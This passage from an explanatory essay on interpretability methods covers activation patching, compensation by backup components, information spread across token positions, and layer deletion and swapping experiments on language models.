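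They call this a dilemma because restricting the map to linear functions avoids the problem but may miss information that a network stores non-linearly. The practical answer is to choose the type of map before looking at the results and apply the same procedure to an untrained network. A match is informative only if the untrained network scores much lower. Training does make a difference here, since simpler maps became sufficient as language models learned the task.

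The phrase and syntax studies all use restricted maps. Geiger and colleagues swapped unmodified states, Boguraev and colleagues used a single direction, and McCoy and colleagues used a fixed formula that performed badly when they assigned the wrong kind of positions. Even with a restricted map, searching over many layers and positions gives a method many chances to succeed, so the final score has to come from texts not used in the search.

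### Backup components and scattered states

A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one because other parts of the model may compensate. Rohweder and colleagues observed one such case, the Hydra effect. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which normally inactive components took over when researchers removed another.

Swapping is safer than removing, because the state keeps a realistic value and we can test for a particular change. But a backup may also respond to a changed value, and the model may contain a second copy elsewhere. Swapping all the suspected copies together, or holding later components at their original values, can reveal an effect that compensation hides. A swap can fail because of compensation, but this possibility does not weaken the evidence from a successful swap.

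Information about a constituent can also be spread across the states at several words. In GPT-OSS-20b, McCoy and colleagues could usually replace a word by editing only the states at that word. Moving a word to another grammatical position worked substantially less often unless they also edited the states at other words. In their account, the states at later words carry traces of earlier words, so the old structure is still available to the model after an edit at a single position.

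Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, found a related gap in Qwen3-32B between the effect of patching one state and the effect of rewriting the whole question. They studied rewrites that changed the model's answer from correct to wrong. Even a careful calculation of the patch's effect left much of the rewrite's effect unexplained, because the other positions still held their original states and later attention could draw on them.

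The obvious remedy is to patch more positions, but replacing every position in a layer makes the later layers process the source text. Success is then guaranteed, so it isn't evidence about a constituent. Researchers can instead start with the constituent's last word and add positions gradually, comparing each set with an equally large set elsewhere. The work on split words did something similar on a smaller scale, patching the last fragment first and then the middle ones.

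Some interpretability teams once aimed to explain whole networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that Anthropic's team had moved from its long-term aim of fully understanding models' mechanisms to research likely to help AI safety work within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Testing one constituent requires much less than explaining a whole network, but the result applies only to the chosen node, texts and outputs.

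### Deleting and swapping layers

Intervening on entire layers can help test the claim that layers build larger units in order. If layer 5 builds phrases and layer 6 joins them into clauses, running layer 6 first should seriously damage the model's performance, because the phrases it joins would not exist yet.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, either deleted a layer or swapped it with its neighbour in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. When they deleted a layer, the residual connection carried the state past it. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and those with more layers were more robust. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so neighbouring layers seem able to work in either order in many cases.

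The first layer was the main exception. Deleting or swapping it severely damaged performance, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other barely increased prediction error.

Lad and colleagues propose four stages. Early layers combine nearby tokens into words and names, and the next ones build up features of the context. From about the middle of the network, layers turn these features into candidate predictions, and the last layers sharpen the choice. They stress that the boundaries are fuzzy, that several stages can occur at once, and that individual tokens may follow a different course. Only the first stage resembles a level in the common account, and the last two concern the next token rather than sentences or paragraphs.

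This is good evidence against a strict scheme with one level per layer, but weaker evidence against a looser order in which each level occupies several layers, since swapping neighbours within such a group might do little harm. Redundancy could also hide a real order. Average next-token accuracy is a coarse measure, because a model can predict many tokens from the last few words even if it has lost information about a clause.

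Researchers could run a sharper test by combining the two kinds of intervention, first swapping two layers and then repeating the node swaps from the "is" and "are" example. If the word node still behaved as the tree predicts but the phrase node no longer did, the order of those two layers would matter for building the phrase.
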